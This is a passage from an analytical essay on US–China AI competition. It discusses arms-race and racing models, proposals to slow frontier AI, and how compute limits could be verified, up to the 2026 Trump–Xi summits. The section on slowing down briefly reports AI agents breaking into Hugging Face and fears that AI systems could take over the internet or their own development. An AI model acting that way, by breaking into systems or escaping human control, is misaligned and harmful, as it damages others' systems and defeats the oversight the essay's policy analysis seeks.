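| 0.8 and 0.1 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.16 | They settle at 150 and 62.5 |

In the last row, one country is very nervous and the other is calm. The nervous country arms heavily, but the build-up still levels off because its rival hardly reacts.

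Richardson found that his equations closely fitted the military spending of Europe's two alliances from 1909 to 1913. But that period gave him only four yearly changes to fit, and later attempts to fit the equations to other arms races have had mixed results. The equations also leave out strategic calculation. Richardson said they described "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

For AI, a more serious problem is that the model assumes a unit of armaments always has the same value. Suppose that x and y count chips, and that better software makes every chip v times as powerful without raising its cost. If each government reacts to its rival's total strength, a and b are multiplied by v, while m and n stay the same. The build-up in the first row would then grow without limit once v exceeded 2, even if neither government became more hostile or less concerned about cost.

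Governments might instead react to the gap between the rival's strength and their own. Equal progress on both sides could then never cause a runaway arms race, because a country's own better chips would reassure it as much as its rival's frightened it. Jervis's first condition matters here because a country's own strength is reassuring only if it offers some protection, and a better cyber weapon does not protect a power grid.

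The equations also represent armaments as accumulating gradually. But if the first country to build a certain kind of AI could dominate the rest, the outcome would depend on the order in which countries finish.

### Trading safety for speed

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016) modelled a race of this kind in *Racing to the Precipice*.

1. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill matters a lot compared with risk-taking.
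2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, because precautions slow it down.
3. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster that harms everyone equally.
4. Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e. The quantity e is "enmity". When it is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

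Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. The follower would then get almost s − Δ instead of (1 − e)s, where e is the level of enmity, so it is tempted to overtake unless s is at most Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if that is lower. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80% under full enmity (e = 1) and 20% when e is 0.25.

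Great powers can be very hostile to each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a warning from Hendrycks and colleagues that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind, thinking like those who said "Better dead than Red" during the Cold War.

More competitors also make the race more dangerous. If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1. With μ at 2 and full enmity (e = 1), two teams would take full precautions, but five would each choose a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. The triple-risk paper cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aiming at artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could have competed with today's leading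 companies, so there are far fewer serious contestants.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's most surprising finding is that information can increase the danger. The next table gives the chance of disaster with two teams.

| Case | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

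In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know where they stand. A team without that knowledge can expect an average chance of winning, so it has less reason to take risks than one that knows a rival is close. When teams already know their own position, learning their rival's as well raises the risk in the second row and lowers it in the third.

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager argue in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) that openness has two opposing effects. Rivals compete harder and cut more corners when they discover that they are close, but can relax when they discover that they are far apart. The overall effect depends on the kind of race. By this reasoning, publishing detailed comparisons of American and Chinese models is riskier when they are a few weeks apart than when they are two years apart.

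In the racing model, everyone already knows that the others are building, and the danger comes from learning how close they are. This is compatible with Debs and Monteiro's model of preventive war, in which better detection favours peace, because detection there means finding out whether a rival is building something in secret. Governments could therefore gain from proof that no secret project exists while keeping the details of their permitted projects private.

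A large, visible lead gives the leader time to be careful, but it may also convince the follower that it has to attack before the lead becomes decisive. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a "healthy lead" and use part of it for safety. The triple-risk paper objects that this plan assumes China would not start a preventive war in the meantime, and that Washington would choose to use the lead for safety once it had one.

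The racing model probably exaggerates the conflict between safety and speed. Customers avoid unreliable products, and some safety research makes AI systems more useful. The model also lets each team choose only once, whereas real companies can slow down when they see a warning. But companies can disagree about the same warning, and then the least cautious one may determine the outcome for everyone.

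### Does "arms race" fit?

Scholars usually reserve the term "arms race" for rivals that build up their armed forces unusually fast in response to each other. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military AI did not qualify. Armed forces were adopting AI much as they had adopted computers, and AI made up less than 1% of the Pentagon's budget. Scharre still worried that, even without a surge in spending, fear of falling behind could lead armed forces to use systems before testing them properly.

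Spending has surged since then, though mostly outside the armed forces. Martin writes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that investment in AI could reach 2.5% of American GDP next year, not far below the roughly 3% spent on defence. Executives cite Chinese competition as a reason to hurry. But OpenAI would have to keep up with Anthropic even if China had no AI industry, so the total is weak evidence of how strongly the two countries are reacting to each other.

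American leaders talk as if they were in a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, and President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Yet his administration has loosened controls on the chips that China would need to win the race.

The evidence for a Chinese race to superintelligence is weaker. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in the triple-risk paper, concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The paper adds that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, and compares them to earlier interest groups that exaggerated foreign threats to get policies they wanted. It finds little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. Chinese experts reportedly emphasize applying AI widely, which points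 to a different strategy from the American one. Brookings' June 2026 podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* discusses this contrast.

This evidence is limited because a government would not announce a secret project. Chinese companies are also clearly trying to catch up with American ones. That commercial effort is different from a state bid for dominance, but an anxious American official may not be able to tell them apart.

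"Arms race" therefore describes the competition in AI models poorly, at least between the two governments. It fits chips somewhat better because each side's policy responds to the other's, even though neither is simply accumulating weapons. American controls led China to spend more on its own chip industry, and Chinese progress then became an argument for tighter controls.

Calling the competition a race can also affect how it develops. In the last row of the Richardson table, the build-up levelled off because the calm country's reaction was only 0.1. If constant talk of a race made that country more nervous and pushed its reaction above 0.2, the build-up would grow without limit. The triple-risk paper warns that China may feel compelled to race if the American account of the competition takes hold, even if that account is wrong today.

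### The calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for slower AI development. Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown what a badly behaved group of AI systems might do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet by infecting computers on a huge scale.

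"Pacing", as Amodei uses the word, does not mean stopping. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. The plan has three steps:

- Each leading company gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with their governments' help.
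- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

Within nine hours, the leaders of the three other top American developers had endorsed the idea (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies also signed a statement asking for the tools to pace automated AI development.

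Endorsing an essay is a weak signal because it requires little sacrifice. Altman sent a stronger one when he announced that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic's offer to admit evaluators was also a stronger signal, provided that they can report what they find.

Amodei acknowledges that the American lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down on their own. This resembles the result of the racing model, in which the size of the lead limits how much safety the leader can choose. The limit is tight. If the lead is three months and American companies work at half speed while Chinese ones continue as before, the lead will be gone in six months, and the slowdown will have added only three months. Amodei hopes for more, "an extra year or two". The United States could gain more time if its private models are further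 ahead than its public ones, or if Chinese developers depend on American models to improve their own. Otherwise it would need China to slow down too.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, objected that slowing down would let less cautious adversaries catch up. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to begin without waiting for the government, and said that a refusal would show the proposal to be an election ploy or an attempt to shape regulation in their favour. His challenge is fair for the first step, which a company can take alone, but less fair for the second, because a company that slowed down by itself would mostly lose its position to a competitor.

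Others doubted that the industry should set its own limits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a race for customers and investors is likely to lead to bad outcomes, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares, so a limit that everyone observed could preserve its lead. This conflict of interest is a reason for someone outside the industry to set the limit, but a limit may still be necessary.

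In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than demonstrates, that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. A slightly better model does not obviously outweigh advantages in manufacturing, energy and alliances. If AI became powerful enough to make those advantages irrelevant, nobody could assume that the United States would still control it. If a short Chinese lead would be tolerable, American companies could slow down for longer than their own lead lasts.

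Even companies that agree to slow down would face considerable practical obstacles. Leicht and Singer (2026) note in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that the industry has not agreed on how to define a safe pace. The definition might be based on a model's abilities, the compute used to train it, or the share of compute used for research. If one major company refused to take part, the risk could remain almost as high as before. The president might also be able to use antitrust law to stop competitors from coordinating, and Trump showed no interest in helping them.

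Martin describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma because neither wants to slow down first. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, however, each would prefer to race ahead while the other slowed down. Jervis contrasted this with the stag hunt, in which each prefers joint restraint and abandons it only if it fears the other will. If executives believe that an uncontrolled AI would ruin the winner too, they are closer to a stag hunt, and reliable evidence of what their competitors are doing might be enough to maintain restraint. But both companies have been preparing share sales that would value them at more than a trillion dollars. If investors reward whoever pulls ahead, the agreement will also need penalties.

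Neither government accepted the proposal. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that Trump sees AI leadership as central to the competition with China, and that Congress was divided and inactive. According to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), a Fortune story, Trump said the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. On the same day, China's foreign ministry dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering". Some in China saw the calls for a slowdown as another attempt to preserve the American lead. Singer thinks Beijing could change its position if Chinese companies begin to see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

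Ten days later, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a further exchange in November. Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes ambitious joint action very difficult. Trade threats might push China towards a slowdown, as Salib proposes, but they could also look to Beijing like the containment it already suspects.

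Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the United States and China to be able to warn each other promptly about serious incidents involving their AI models. Such a channel would require much less of China than a slowdown would. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

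Amodei has meanwhile turned to American legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses his follow-up, which proposes mandatory risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and a speed limit meant to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development. A domestic speed limit would bind every American developer, including any that refused a voluntary agreement, but not Chinese developers. A pact that covered both countries would require each to check what the other was doing inside its data centres.

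## Limits that both sides can check

Two rivals that limit their arms equally can keep the same balance of power and spend less, yet such agreements have been rare. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse them because inspectors who can confirm compliance may also learn things that would help their own side win a war. They find the usual explanation, that each state fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state could end its rival's fear by letting it inspect anything.

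### Agreements without inspectors

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm and the other watches it. Debs and Monteiro took the chance of detection as given, but here the state that might arm can raise it by admitting inspectors. If it admits none, the watching state has to rely on its own satellites and spies. An agreement without inspections then holds only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V].

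- δ is the value of a benefit next period compared with the same benefit now. It is close to 1 for a patient state.
- λ is the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds.
- τ is the chance that the watching state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- S is what the two states together save by keeping the agreement instead of falling back into an arms race or war.
- k is the cost of one period of arming.
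- W is what the future is worth to the arming state once it has its new weapons.
- V is what the future is worth to it if the agreement collapses before it has them.

The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from arming minus its cost. The left side is the expected penalty. S is the largest reward the watching state could offer for compliance. A state that cheats loses that reward if the watching state detects the attempt. It also loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, because it will then reveal its new weapons to get better terms.

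As an illustration, suppose a period is a month and the two states share benefits worth 100 in total. Let δ = 0.99, S = 10, k = 0.5, W = 70 and V = 20. The table shows how good detection must be as cheating becomes quicker or less rewarding.

| Chance that a month of cheating succeeds (λ) | Gain from success (W − V) | Detection needed (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 16% |
| 10% | 50 | 39% |
| 20% | 50 | 94% |
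| 25% | 50 | Even 100% is not enough |
| 10% | 25 | 11% |

The last row shows the advantage of a modest limit. Coe and Vaynman note that holding a technically skilled state to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than holding it to none, because a few hidden weapons would matter less if the state were already allowed a hundred. By the same reasoning, a rule that let both countries keep strong AI would be easier to monitor than a ban.

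The fourth row is the worrying one for AI. Coe and Vaynman assume that λ is small because the watching state can react quickly. On that assumption, good enough monitoring can always support an agreement, provided it reveals only whether the other state is arming. But if a secret AI project could succeed before a rival government had time to respond, even certain detection might come too late.

### What inspectors also learn

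When satellites and spies are not enough, inspections can improve detection, but they may also reveal how to attack a base or how weak an army is. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. The inspected state has to reveal enough to prove its compliance, but not so much that its rival would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement.

In the example with λ at 10%, a watching state that could detect 20% of attempts by itself would get 70 from an arms race or war. Inspections could raise that payoff to about 75.5 before the watching state would rather break the agreement. The next table assumes that the inspected state loses whatever inspections add to the watching state's payoff from an arms race or war.

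| What each extra 10 percentage points of detection add to the watching state's prospects in a conflict | Detection needed | Most detection the inspected state can safely allow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 75% |
| 4 | 54% | 34% |

If inspections leak little, any level of detection between 41% and 75% would satisfy both states. If they leak a lot, no level would, because inspections that detect 34% of attempts do not reassure the watching state and anything more intrusive endangers the inspected one. The required level is also higher because a watching state with better prospects in a conflict would demand a larger share of the benefits, leaving less to reward compliance.

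Iraq faced this problem before the 2003 invasion. Saddam Hussein's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them. But he also lived in them, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes also handled his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and in captured recordings Iraqi officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved such sites. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

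Debs and Monteiro thought inspections could not have proved that Iraq had no weapons programme. Coe and Vaynman disagree, because American investigators settled the question at modest cost after the invasion. But those investigators worked in an occupied country, so their success is only limited evidence of what inspectors could have done while Saddam was in power.

The naval treaties between the world wars avoided the trade-off. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of a new one. The Washington and London treaties therefore limited large warships without inspections, and held back naval competition until the mid-1930s. Aircraft and armies were harder to limit this way, because a factory could switch from airliners to bombers and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. France wanted inspections.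 Britain refused, partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and inspectors would have shown France that Britain could not keep its promise to defend it.

Most Cold War agreements also relied on outside observation. American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a freeze of nuclear delivery systems in 1964 but agreed to similar limits in SALT I in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which could by then count missile silos.

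In 1980, the United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating over smaller missiles carried on trucks, which satellites could not reliably count. The United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then concluded that it could not accept them at its own factories. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 provided for more limited inspections. The United States had devised a sensor for missile factory exits that could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but the United States judged that it would detect enough of them.

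Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three very different settings, which together account for about 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The trade-off is therefore a common obstacle, but three settings are too few to establish how often it mattered more than domestic politics or a wish for superiority.

### Technology that is everywhere

Almost every military technology has civilian uses, so dual use alone does not rule out an agreement. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, studied 24 technologies and found that whether an agreement is feasible depends on two features. The first is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use, which determines how closely they have to inspect. The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces, which determines how much else they would see.

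| | Few uses | Many uses across the economy and armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreement is possible with little or no access for inspectors |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: needs intrusive inspections, but states can tolerate them | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no agreements |

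Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are widespread in both civilian and military use, and whose civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. AI models seem to belong there, because companies and armed forces both use them widely, and the same model can write software for a bank or plan a cyberattack. A large data centre is much easier to see than a model, but its purpose is still hard to tell.

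Governments can make some technologies easier to inspect by keeping their different uses apart. American and Soviet missile silos looked nothing like civilian launch sites, although both housed rockets, because the two countries built them differently and in different places. The United States and China could agree to do their largest training runs at dedicated sites, away from military and customer work. Inspectors would then see fewer unrelated secrets, but companies could no longer switch those chips to whatever work was most profitable.

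NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, considers comparing AI with weapons a category error. It argues that arms control was built to count and cap weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability, and countries compete over its inputs, such as compute, chip factories, talent and energy. This is a good argument against counting AI models, but a weaker one against monitoring compute, an input that comes in units inspectors can count.

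### A duty to declare large training runs

An agreement could require only a warning, without limiting AI development. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, works through a case in which the United States and China must declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation on specified chips, and must accept monitoring of those runs. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, thinks both might want this if neither expected a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A leader that expected a lasting monopoly would benefit from secrecy and have no reason to join.

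Monitors would need to know how many of these chips each country has, how they are connected and how heavily their owners use them. They might also need some information about the training. Private organisations hold most of this information, so national law would have to require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large data centres to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A secretariat run jointly by the two governments would compare these records with the chip inventories, and could ask to visit a site if they did not match. Other countries would also have to cooperate, including those in Southeast Asia where Chinese companies rent compute.

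A military planner could use the same information to see how quickly a country can gather compute in an emergency, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. A competitor could also learn how a leading laboratory organises its training.

Better analysis makes this leak worse because a rival can learn more from the same data. A rival might work out when a laboratory will finish its next model by combining seemingly harmless weekly totals of chip use with electricity consumption, satellite images, job advertisements and published research. A government cannot take back records it has already handed over, so it also has to consider what a rival's future AI might infer from them. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) made the general point that better monitoring technology does not always make arms control easier, because it can also improve espionage.

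Daley describes a loop that could follow, in which fear of espionage leads a government to share less and its rival becomes less sure that the government is complying. Critics in the rival country use this uncertainty to demand more access, which makes the fear of espionage worse. AI speeds up the loop because it extracts more from shared data and changes quickly enough to keep everyone uncertain.

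Daley wants to slow the loop with monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else, as the INF sensor did. The inspected government should also be able to check what these systems have collected and kept. Researchers have reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley says it is still conjecture that this would work for frontier AI against a hostile government.

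An international body could collect the information and report only whether each country was complying. Coe and Vaynman note that this would avoid the trade-off in principle, but both countries would have to trust the body to be impartial and to keep out spies. The CIA penetrated the inspection teams in Iraq even though they worked for the United Nations.

### Three inspections or seven

No monitoring system would catch every violation, so governments would have to decide how much risk to accept. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers reflected political judgements about how much uncertainty was tolerable, and Daley stresses that neither came from seismology.

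Suppose that 50 tremors a year had looked suspicious, that five of them were secret tests, and that inspectors chose which sites to visit at random. Three visits would have had a 28% chance of reaching at least one test, and seven visits a 55% chance. Whether either chance was enough to deter secret tests would have depended on how much the Soviet Union stood to gain from testing and to lose if caught, and no instrument could measure that.

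The two governments disagreed about other matters, including how inspections would work. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection.

Real technical doubts can also serve a political purpose. Opponents of a complete ban on nuclear tests pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by detonating it in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but how practical it was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a limit on AI training will also be able to describe ways to hide a training run, some of them realistic.

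Daley recommends that experts from both countries test monitoring methods together before their governments take fixed positions. The Group of Scientific Experts set a precedent by developing much of the system for monitoring nuclear tests before countries agreed on a comprehensive ban. But its work took two decades, and monitoring methods for AI would be needed much sooner.

### Counting chips, visiting sites and signing records

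Suppose the agreement covered any run of more than 10²⁷ operations. About 290,000 Nvidia H100s could reach that threshold in 100 days at 40% of their peak speed. Three methods could help detect an undeclared run of this size, but some are much closer to being ready than others.

**Chip inventories** could start soon, because a handful of companies make almost all AI chips and keep records of their sales. It would be hard to count the chips already in use, especially the smuggled ones. If China failed to declare just over 6% of the compute that the Institute for Progress expects its companies to have at the end of 2026, the undeclared chips would be enough for the run. An inventory also wouldn't show what the declared chips are being used for.

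**Data-centre inspection** is partly possible today. A site with 290,000 H100s would need roughly 400 megawatts, and satellites can spot buildings of that size. Inspectors could count chips and trace cables with existing technology, but the United States and China have no agreed procedure for admitting them. Anthropic's offer to admit independent evaluators is a much easier step, because the company can choose people it trusts. Visits could miss a training run divided among many small sites, or one that began after the inspectors left.

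An agreement could also exempt military sites. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gave inspectors close access to reactors and enrichment plants but did not monitor the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman defend that choice, arguing that access to the bases might have helped the United States choose targets. The exemption would be riskier for AI, because a military data centre could carry out the run that the agreement was meant to reveal.

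**Chips that sign records of their own use** could provide evidence about the periods between inspections. Each chip could use a secret digital key to sign a record of how much work it had done, along with a short code calculated from the model it was training. The developer would later show that its declared training run produced the same codes. With suitable cryptography, the developer could prove this without revealing the model or the training method.

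This is the least ready of the three methods. Some data-centre chips can already prove that they are genuine and running approved software, but that does not show how much training they have done. A working system would have to resist a government that owned the chips and could take them apart. It would also have to cover Chinese chips and the millions of older ones already in use. Random checks would help against tampering. If a government had altered 5% of the chips at a site, examining 60 chips at random would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. Trust in the manufacturer would be harder to establish, since China has already accused Nvidia of hiding functions in the H20.

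All three methods become less useful as training becomes more efficient. Suppose better training techniques cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year.

| Time since the agreement | Operations needed for the same ability | H100s needed for a 100-day run | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 400 megawatts |
| Two years | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
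| Four years | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 5 megawatts |

After four years, a developer could train the same model in an ordinary-looking building, using far less compute than the threshold. Governments could lower the threshold each year, but they would then have to monitor many more companies and expose more of their secrets. They could instead leave it unchanged, but it would then cover only the largest new projects. This would still be useful, because the most capable models would probably continue to need the most compute.

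Even the largest projects might escape a rule about training. Daley points out that a model can gain abilities without a new training run by using more compute to reason when it answers. A thief who copied a finished model would not need a training run either. A company could also automate its research with thousands of copies of an existing model without having to declare anything, and many people fear this more than any single training run. Daley therefore describes training compute as a practical warning sign for the near term, which governments would have to revise as the technology changed.

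A warning also has to come in time. If monitors discovered a secret training run only after the developer had finished and copied the model, they would be too late to prevent it. Daley proposes that chips report during training and that governments agree in advance on graduated responses, such as more inspections or a loss of market access.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The understandings Trump and Xi reached in 2026 are much more modest than Daley's case. Besides the AI dialogue, their September summit produced the incident channel Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had wanted. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry added that the two countries' militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications,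 according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

The incident channel is the most practical of these steps, but it lacks rules. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. By 17 November, neither government had announced a separate date for that month's round of the dialogue.

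Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him applying the pledge first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". The second wording would leave out much of what armed drones do.

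China's published account is vaguer. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reports that Xi again called for AI to stay under human control, but it does not mention an agreement about military decisions. Beijing may have agreed to more than it published, but for now the evidence for the military pledge is an American official's description. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

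| Understanding | Can the other side check it? |
|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Yes, since officials either meet or do not, but meeting does not limit anyone's AI |
| AI incident channel | It can test the line, but would have to discover an incident by other means to know that a warning was missing |
| Military crisis communications | It can see whether the memorandum is signed and whether anyone answers in a crisis |
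| Human involvement in major military action | Hardly at all from outside, because a weapon can look the same whether or not it waits for human approval |

Inspecting military software to confirm human involvement would make the trade-off most severe, because it would reveal how each country's weapons choose targets and communicate. Human involvement also guarantees little by itself. An analyst was supervising the chatbot whose error nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship.

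The pledge may hold anyway. Under Coe and Vaynman's inequality, an agreement needs no detection if a state expects to lose more than it gains by cheating. Neither Trump nor Xi has an obvious reason to want software to start a war without them, so each would probably keep control of that decision with or without a promise. The temptation to cheat would be greater during a war. If jamming cut the links between drones and their operators, the side that let its drones choose their own targets could have a large advantage.

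Domestic politics could make a stronger agreement possible. Vaynman (2026) argues that uncertainty from events such as a change of leadership can lead rivals to make arms control agreements. States that had relied on informal understandings tend to choose light monitoring as a hedge, while those that had expected deception tend to take a calculated risk on intensive verification. China holds a leadership congress in 2027 and the United States elects a new president in 2028, so each country may soon be less sure what the other will want.

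A practical next step would be to publish a list of reportable incidents. The list would reveal few secrets, and when an incident later became public, each government could judge whether the other should have sent a warning. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that leave out sensitive details. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
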